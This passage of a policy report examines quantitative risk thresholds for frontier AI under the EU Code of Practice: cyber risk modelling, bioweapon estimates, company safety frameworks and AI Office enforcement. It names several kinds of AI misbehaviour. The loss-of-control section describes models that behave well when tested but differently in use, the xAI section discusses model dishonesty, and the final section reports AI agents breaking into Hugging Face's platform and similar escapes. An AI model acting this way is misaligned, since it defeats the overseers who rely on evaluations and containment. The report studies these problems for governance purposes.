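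The modeller then splits the scenario into four factors: how many groups carry out this kind of attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The modeller usually has to split the chance of success again, because an attacker has to get into a network, move through it and steal or encrypt the data, and failure at any step ends the attack. If an attack has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.

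Experts find small steps easier to judge than a whole attack. But any list of steps leaves out some routes a real attacker might take. Two experts may also picture different routes when they estimate the same step, in which case their combined figures may not describe any possible attack.

The modeller next estimates each factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model of a given ability. Direct measurements are rare, so Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. They show an expert one task and ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

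The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The modeller repeats the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty. The answers form a curve that links benchmark performance to probability, and anyone can later use it to look up the probability for a new AI model.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws one value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

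### An example with errors of a factor of three

Suppose experts estimate what ransomware gangs that target small firms could do with a new AI model, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| Factor | Without AI | With the model: best guess | With the model: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 | 10 to 90 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 10 | 12 | 4 to 36 |
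| Chance that an attack succeeds | 3% | 6% | 2% to 18% |
| Damage per success | €3 million | €3 million | €1 million to €9 million |
| Expected damage per year | €18 million | €65 million | €0.8 million to €5.2 billion |

If all four best guesses are three times too high, the true figure is €0.8 million a year. If all four are three times too low, it is €5.2 billion, more than 6,000 times as much.

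The errors will rarely all be in the same direction. If they are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the total has a 90 per cent chance of lying between about €7 million and €580 million. That is an uncertainty of a factor of nine in each direction, compared with a factor of three for each estimate.

Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a model that makes attacks more likely to succeed should also attract more gangs. An expert who underestimates one factor will therefore probably underestimate the other. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure this link, but their simulation keeps each expert's answers together, which preserves any tendency to be consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

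If the limit on expected damage is €10 billion a year, the model passes even in the worst case in the table. If the limit is €100 million, the model passes on the best guess, but there is a 37 per cent chance that the true figure is above the limit. The average over all the possibilities is about €160 million, because a few very high results pull it up, so the model would fail if the rule used the average. Whoever sets the limit therefore also has to decide which estimate to compare with it.

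Setting a limit on catastrophes requires still more information, because the simulation gives a range for the average yearly damage, not for the damage in an unusually bad year. In the example, there is a 5 per cent chance that the average exceeds €580 million, but this does not show how often a single year would cost €10 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such rare disasters separately, warning that their method otherwise probably underestimates the total risk where a few huge events cause much of the harm.

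### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It describes the steps of each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' objectives into 14 kinds. It measures AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.

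Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The researchers planned to collect up to 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and to hold a second round after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, they had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

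In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction looks like an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, even where the best guess had barely changed.

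The "current" AI in these results is now a year old. It could solve 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench tasks. The researchers designed the curves for reuse with new scores, so they can update the results without starting again. But once a model solves every task, they cannot use the curves to distinguish it from a more capable one, and the experts have to start again with a harder benchmark.

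### How far the estimators disagree

Data on losses from AI-assisted attacks are too sparse to check these figures, so the best evidence of their error is how much the estimators disagree. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps accumulated when the researchers multiplied the factors, and in some cases the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed more than tenfold.

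The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities. An expert whose answer is far from the others' ought to give a wider range. The researchers measured how well the experts did this with a correlation, where 1 would be perfect, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's figure was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that estimate. Closer agreement would not have proved the experts right, since all nine could be wrong in the same direction.

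An earlier test was more encouraging. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber risk model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to a specialist reviewer, who objected to all three. A competent reviewer can therefore catch planted errors about attacks without AI, which reviewers can judge from experience. The test provides little evidence about estimates of what future AI would add.

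One critic commenting on SaferAI's forum post suspected that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than the modelling. The reply to *Quantitative AI risk assessment* conceded that some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the step they were estimating, and said SaferAI was working on better indicators, including realistic simulated networks and incident records.

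The critic had a point, because test scores alone do not show how much harm a model could cause. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper, notes that no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats such as autonomous ransomware attacks. Experts have to supply that link entirely from their own judgement. If two experts give only final estimates of 1 per cent and 20 per cent, nobody can see why they differ. But if they write out the steps behind their estimates, the whole gap may turn out to come from a single step, and researchers can then design a test for it.

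The AI Office could not use even accurate estimates of this kind to determine whether a provider had exceeded a limit. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because determined users can still get around most safeguards. For a provider with better safeguards, the calculation would also need to include the chance that an attacker defeats them. The researchers also leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt.

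The estimates assume that all the attackers in a scenario use AI of a certain ability. They do not measure how much risk one more AI model adds when competitors already sell similar ones, which a threshold for each model would require. The nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues say that covering a larger share accurately would take many more risk models. For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using the estimates for comparisons, such as which danger to tackle first.

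### Biological weapons

Biological attacks are rare, so modellers have little data, but they can rule out very high estimates. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, for example, its yearly probability is unlikely to have been above 6 per cent. But that record would fit a probability of 1 in 1,000 as well as one of 1 in 100,000. Modellers therefore could not tell from the record alone whether the risk was above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000, even before AI.

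Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, divide an attack by non-state actors into research, procurement, building and deployment. Their score is meant to correspond to expected casualties per incident, a unit the public can easily understand. Because this score does not estimate the number of incidents, they also propose a cumulative score for total expected casualties, which depend on how many people attempt an attack.

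According to GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, AI performance on biological tests is improving markedly, but it is unclear what this means for the risk. The report gives its author's low, middle and high estimates alongside those of its reviewers to show both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

Murray and colleagues describe related work by Righetti and Halstead, who estimate risk from hypothetical test results. They estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Conditional estimates like this suit a field with so little data, because a trial could measure the effect on students in a safe version of the task, and the rest of the estimate would rely on judgement.

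Experts disagree about the effect on novices too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the contribution of language models alone as "debated", and reports clearer risks when people combine them with specialised biological tools. Much of the doubt is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and can't easily learn from text.

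Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on inexperience as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success is evidence against treating inexperience as a near-certain obstacle, though it doesn't establish that an amateur could grow a dangerous virus. If one expert thinks 1 in 10,000 novices would succeed and another thinks 1 in 100, their estimates of the yearly risk differ by a factor of 100 even if they agree on everything else.

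### Loss of control and manipulation

Loss of control cannot happen without an AI system, so there is no figure for this risk in a world without AI. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but note that the step on baseline risk applies differently. In the discussion under the forum post, SaferAI's side agreed that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case.

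The calculation fits less well when the AI model itself is the source of the danger. In a cyberattack, modellers can count criminal groups and their attempts, but a thousand copies of a model may share the same flaw, so they can't be treated as independent sources of risk. Campos also warns that situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise its circumstances, could drastically undermine the value of evaluations. A model that detects it is being tested might behave well in every trial but differently in use.

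Some researchers have turned to systems engineering instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on a technique for finding ways that people or machines can lose control of a larger system, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. Such an analysis can help a provider find missing safeguards, but on its own it identifies hazardous scenarios without estimating how likely they are.

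Murray and colleagues also list harmful manipulation as an intended use, but they exclude diffuse harms that build up through a chain of effects, which some manipulation causes. Someone can count a fraud's victims and losses, but a campaign that gradually makes voters distrust elections has no obvious unit of harm and no clear moment of success. Even in their cyber models, the researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which attackers trick people into helping them.

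### What experts thought about thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* records what experts thought in autumn 2024, before most of this modelling existed. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD published it in August 2025. They invited 379 people, most of them from an OECD expert network, and 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Participants came in similar numbers from academia, government, business and civil society, and rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

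| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and check | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
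| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| A model above a risk threshold should never be deployed | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts doubted risk estimates and capability tests almost equally. This weakens the case for capability thresholds as a measurable alternative to risk thresholds, though a test is still easier to repeat than a risk estimate. The experts also supported the two kinds of threshold almost equally, with average ratings of 1.13 for capability thresholds and 1.07 for risk thresholds.

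Business respondents were less worried about the limits of model evaluations, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for the others. The published averages are consistent with groups of only 12 and 33 people, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Respondents gave lukewarm support to making thresholds numerical. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. Overall, respondents rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and preferred separate ones for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

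The experts rejected letting companies alone set thresholds more firmly than any other statement in the survey. They favoured having panels set them. The final Code is closer to letting companies decide, although the AI Office can challenge a provider's choice.

The researchers did not ask respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that the survey may have implied they are. Its lead author, Jonas Schuett, also co-wrote the paper with Koessler and Anderljung, and some of the survey's statements closely follow that paper. Support for letting risk thresholds "inform" decisions may therefore partly reflect how the researchers framed the issue.

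### Which of the four risks could have a number now

The case for a numerical estimate is strongest for cyber offence, provided the estimate is a range for a specific, common type of attack. A provider could defend an estimate such as "€10 million to €1 billion a year from ransomware attacks on small firms" if it published its assumptions. Regulators could use such a range to require further tests, or to block a release if the whole range lay above the limit. If the range included the limit, it would be much harder to defend as a strict test of the model. An estimate of all cyber risk would also be much harder to defend.

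Cyber estimates are also the easiest to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues say modellers should review their assumptions if their model predicts ten times as much damage but consistent loss statistics show no change. A strict limit would be easier to defend if separate expert panels reached similar totals and trials on realistic networks measured how much AI helps attackers. But Murray and colleagues point out that some scenarios can't be tested realistically, such as elite state hackers attacking espionage targets.

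For biological weapons, providers could justify a numerical estimate for part of the path to harm, such as the share of novices who complete a safe version of the laboratory work with AI help. An estimate of the yearly probability of mass death would still depend mostly on judgement, and its range would probably be too wide to check against a limit of 1 in 10,000. More laboratory trials would narrow the range for novices' success rate, and intelligence agencies could help narrow the range for the number of people trying to make such weapons if they shared their estimates with the AI Office.

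No estimate of the yearly probability of loss of control currently seems defensible. That could change if providers collected enough reports of models evading human oversight in ordinary use, and if researchers showed that behaviour in tests predicts such incidents. The serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires from providers could supply some of this evidence.

Providers could estimate the cost of some kinds of manipulation, such as fraud, once there are better tests of how well AI deceives people. For manipulation that damages elections or public debate, experts would first have to agree on what to count.

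## What providers chose when the choice was theirs

The Code lets each provider decide how much risk it will accept. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published rules, some of them numerical, for judging their models. Most of the numbers define how many deaths or how much damage make a harm serious enough to count, and xAI also has two limits on test results. But in the frameworks that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes and summarises, no company gives a maximum probability of harm.

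### Who signed

The European Commission listed 21 signatories in September 2026. The best-known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 15 are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Pleias, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Dweve, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It announced its decision on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025), two days before the duties began to apply.

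The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have had to set a risk tolerance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may sign the chapter even if it neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk. Many of the 21 signatories are small or specialised firms.

Meta declined to sign the Code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either, though that does not mean they publicly refused. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

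### Numbers for the harm, words for the probability

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California law that requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The March 2026 version also uses the EU's term, systemic risk. Anthropic defines it as "foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm", including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of financial damage. Both figures match those in SB 53.

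OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with a Frontier Governance Framework written for the Californian law and the Code. The document has the same two figures, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. So two of the leading companies adopted a number when a legislature supplied one.

But the number covers only severity. It determines which dangers a company must examine, much as the 10^25 figure determines which models the Act's duties cover. Anthropic uses the words "foreseeable and material" where a risk threshold would have a probability. One model might have a 1 in 50 yearly chance of causing an attack that kills 60 people, and another a 1 in 50,000 chance. A company could call both risks foreseeable, and "material" does not settle which it would accept.

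The same company may also use different figures in different documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company still calls this framework the foundation of its approach. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the threshold in OpenAI's newer document but fall far below the one in the framework. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy likewise reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence.

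The table gives the words that come closest to defining unacceptable risk in each company's public framework.

| Company and document | Operative rule | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Acceptability "depends on the scale and probability of harm", which Anthropic judges by reviewing its risk tiers | Capability threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm"; Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways" | Capability threshold |
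| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Critical levels come from "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm" | Capability threshold |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a benchmark | Test score |

Anthropic's wording is the nearest to a risk threshold because it mentions probability. However, the company bases its decisions on two tiers for each kind of risk, defined by what a model can do. For cyber offence, the lower tier is meaningful assistance to attackers and the higher one is fully autonomous operations. Anthropic sets no maximum acceptable probability for either. The document also applies mainly to models that Anthropic releases to outsiders, and separate processes for some internal uses are still in development.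 The Code's decision rule, by contrast, covers development and use as well as release.

Google DeepMind, part of Google, which signed the Code, distinguishes severe harm from harm that is significant but not severe, and gives no figures for either. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to deploy.

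OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, applied the company's capability threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company wrote that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. Its tests and experts could not show that the model was below the threshold, though OpenAI did not claim that the model had crossed it. Treating such doubt as a warning is one of the better uses of a capability threshold. But outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether OpenAI thought a disastrous attack had become twice as likely or a hundred times as likely.

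The Code seems to have led OpenAI and Anthropic to add risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks it makes compulsory. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. But the contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists tiers for all four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework originally listed cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control. By March 2026 it also had two tiers for manipulation, although Anthropic considers its approach to that risk exploratory.

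A company may also have given the AI Office figures that it left out of its public documents, since the Code requires it to submit an unredacted Framework. The public record therefore shows only that these companies have publicly said which abilities worry them without saying how much risk they will tolerate.

### xAI's limits on test results

xAI is the exception in the table, because it set numerical limits. In an indicator sheet of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute gives both. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI's model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on an internal set of questions that the company developed with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biosecurity. For loss of control, the model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published benchmark for dishonesty. xAI also planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks.

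Suppose a model passes a test by answering only 4 per cent of the restricted queries. A test that uses each question only once does not measure how likely a user is to get an answer by rephrasing it. If the user tries 20 wordings, with a 4 per cent chance each time, the likelihood is 56 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent. Some wordings would always fail and others might nearly always work, so a user who found one that worked could share it.

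The average also does not show which questions the model answered. If the test has 1,000 restricted queries, 4 per cent is 40 answers. xAI has identified five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold detailed help. A model would get the same score whether its 40 answers were scattered, which might be of little use to anyone, or all about one step, which could give an attacker all the help needed with it.

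The limit for loss of control is even harder to connect with harm. A model passes if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases, but xAI does not tie that limit to a scenario in which people lose control of a model. A model's lie about a trivial fact could count as much as a lie about having copied itself to another server. To turn the score into a risk estimate, xAI would have to say how often dishonesty of a given kind leads to an accident, how often somebody catches it in time, and how bad the result would be.

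The institute found no procedure that connects a breach of the thresholds to a decision about release, so it called them effectively non-binding. They may also not qualify as tiers under the Code, which requires tiers to be defined by capabilities. xAI measures the share of restricted queries that a model answers after safeguards are added, and a highly capable model could score zero by refusing them all. The AI Office would have good reason to ask for more if xAI sent it only this document.

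xAI's severity figure does not supply the missing probability either. The company is concerned with events that carry a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of killing more than 100 people or causing damage above $1 billion. "Non-trivial" leaves the same gap as Anthropic's "material".

Still, outsiders can check at least one of xAI's limits more easily than any other rule in the table. Anyone with access to the model can run MASK and compare the result with xAI's limit of one half, though they cannot repeat the weapons test without xAI's questions.

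### A template built from the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) is a template that shows what a company might write if it started from the Code instead of from its own older policy. Its cyber tier covers models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own at no greater cost than human experts. A model reaches that tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A model reaches the AI research tier when it succeeds half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

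Each tier has its own safeguards. Before a company develops a model that reaches the cyber tier, it needs security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model. Before release, it has to monitor for criminal use and check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking functions.

For biological and chemical weapons, METR chose a less direct measure. The tier covers expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The measure is a comparison with three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached an equivalent level. A new model with similar results on biological benchmarks counts as having reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise.

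This is practical because a company can compare benchmark results in days. But it bases the tier on judgements that three companies made about their own products. If all three were too cautious, or not cautious enough, every company that used the template would copy the error. METR also notes that a company whose models have already reached the tier needs a second, higher tier, because the Code requires one that its models have not reached.

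For harmful manipulation, METR inserted a note that the company should define a measurable tier. None of its other tiers includes a probability of harm. The numbers in those tiers are test scores or a death toll that describes the severity of the harm.

Outside checks also weakened between versions. METR's sample based on the Code's third draft required independent verification of high-stakes decisions, whereas in the August 2025 version outside assessment only "may inform decisions".

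When METR revised the template in November 2025, it added that it did not believe the document was state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so if METR is right, a signatory that only filled in the template would not meet that requirement.

### Grades from an advocate

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for stricter rules while the Code's drafters were working, also grades AI companies. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff chose 37 indicators in six domains and collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave a letter grade for each domain they reviewed. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

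The Risk Analysis and Evaluation indicator, one of four in the domain on safety frameworks, includes setting a risk tolerance. To do well, a company must precisely describe the acceptable level of each risk and turn that tolerance into measurable warning signs, each linked to a safeguard. The institute publishes no separate score for this indicator, and reviewers could weigh the four as they liked, so the domain grade is the closest available measure.

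| Company | Signed the Safety and Security chapter or the whole Code? | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C |
| Meta | No | C− |
| xAI | Yes, this chapter only | D |
| Z.ai | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F |

Meta, which refused to sign, did better than two companies that signed. Its latest framework, from April 2026, has three levels of risk and uses benchmark scores to help sort models by cyber risk. Mistral failed because it has published no framework of its own, so the public cannot tell what risk the company accepts. This does not prove a breach, since Mistral could have sent a Framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

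Small differences between the grades mean little. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had all signed the same Chinese industry commitments and none had published a framework, yet DeepSeek received an F and the other two a D−. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C although its score fell only from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28.

The institute's two roles matter most in how it designed the test. The indicator rewards a precise risk tolerance, so a company that considers such precision impossible will lose marks for acting on that belief. The institute also recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", a more explicit request for numbers than any it is known to have published while the Drafters were working. The index is still useful evidence because its quotations from company documents do not depend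 on the institute's view of them.

The institute's account of the Code is less reliable. The November 2025 sheet and the July 2026 index both describe Measure 4.1 as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The official chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires measurable capability tiers and a justification for how the provider uses them. A reader of the institute's version could conclude that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are breaking the Code by not stating how much risk is acceptable, but the official wording permits their approach if they can justify it.

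SaferAI also ranks companies' public frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but had its own panel do the scoring, so agreement between the two would only weakly confirm either one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which gives no grades, concludes that OpenAI's document "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

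### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its voluntary policy with version 3.0. Under version 2.2, each capability threshold triggered a stronger set of safeguards. For weapons of mass destruction, the lower threshold triggered a set called ASL-3, and the higher one could trigger ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

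Version 3.2, from 29 April, shows the effect. In it, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own commitment is more modest. For models that could help produce novel weapons, a category that apparently replaces the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. The policy still covers this dangerous capability, but Anthropic no longer promises a further level of protection in response.

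The index's reviewers were more concerned about pauses, and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own as they approached a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The panel's grade for Anthropic's safety framework still rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, presumably because reviewers gave credit for other parts of it.

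AI Productivity quotes Anthropic as explaining that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. The company had already written in version 2.2 that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some of these weapons.

A numerical limit in Anthropic's policy would probably not have prevented the revision. Suppose the company had promised in 2025 to pause if a model's yearly probability of causing more than 1,000 deaths exceeded 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that in February 2026 its analysts estimated the probability at 1 in 4,000, and a competitor was about to release a similar model. Anthropic could have kept the limit but added that it would pause only if its competitors did too, and the limit would no longer have stopped the release. A number would not have removed the ambiguity either, because a yearly probability is harder to establish than a capability.

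A numerical threshold would have made the retreat easier to see. In the example, anyone who saw the risk estimate could calculate that Anthropic was proceeding at two and a half times the risk it had called unacceptable. Under the actual policy, outsiders have to compare several versions of a long document and argue about whether the new safeguards are weaker. Anthropic published three versions between 24 February and 29 April 2026 alone.

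A limit in the Code would have been harder to avoid than one in a voluntary policy. Anthropic could still have rewritten its own policy, but as a Signatory releasing a model in the EU, it could not have raised the Code's limit or made an exception in response to competitors. However, it would still have estimated the risk itself, so it could have brought a model under the limit by choosing more optimistic assumptions.

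## Whether a public body could still set the limit

The Code lets providers choose how much systemic risk to accept, but the AI Office can challenge their choice. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models, and it could reject a provider's tier without publishing a number of its own. By early December 2026 it had publicly done no more than ask questions. A common limit could still come from official guidance, a revised Code, a standard or new law, although nobody with the authority to set one appears to have announced a plan to.

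### How the AI Office could reject a tier

The AI Office can demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can also restrict market access. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

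Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the AI Office can escalate, starting with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

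Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, but not the Code, so officials who object to a tier have to base their objection on the duties in Article 55. Birch, the invented company whose model took over 14 of 40 simulated networks, treats a model as high-tier only from 20 networks, so it released this one with its existing safeguards. If the AI Office tested the model and found that it also broke into realistic copies of hospital networks in half its attempts, officials could argue that the tier is not "appropriate", because it classes a clearly dangerous model as an ordinary one. If competitors were already using better methods of estimating risk, officials could add that Birch's one-word estimate fell short of the state of the art. Birch's justification for accepting the risk would then fail, as would its claim to have assessed and mitigated that risk as Article 55 requires.

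The AI Office would have to explain only why Birch's line was too high, not where it should have been. But if it rejected Birch's line and accepted Alder's, at 8 networks, other providers would learn that the limit lay between the two. A few more decisions would narrow the range. Together, these decisions would set a public limit, though in test scores rather than probabilities. This would work only if the AI Office published its decisions and providers used comparable tests.

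Birch could defend itself by pointing out that the Commission found the Code adequate, that the Code let Birch choose its own tiers, and that Birch followed every measure. Latham & Watkins note that following the Code does not rule out a fine, though the AI Office will take a company's commitments into account when it sets the amount. Officials would probably do better in court by showing that Birch had ignored evidence than by arguing that the risk was too high, because no law sets a maximum level of risk.

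The Commission could also obtain a numerical limit without imposing one. Before it orders measures under Article 93, it may open a dialogue with the provider and make legally binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. If Birch promised to treat 12 networks as its limit, the Commission could make that promise binding on Birch, but not on other providers.

### What it has done so far

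The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His date seems more likely, since his firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

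The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them or giving misleading answers. All the companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies in early November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

By then officials were also asking about specific incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 OpenAI agents, programs that act without step-by-step human direction, had broken into Hugging Face's platform during testing, and Anthropic had reported similar escapes. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the Commission had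 received incident reports but lacked complete information, and had learned of some cases from the press.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the affair in October, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called it an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible.

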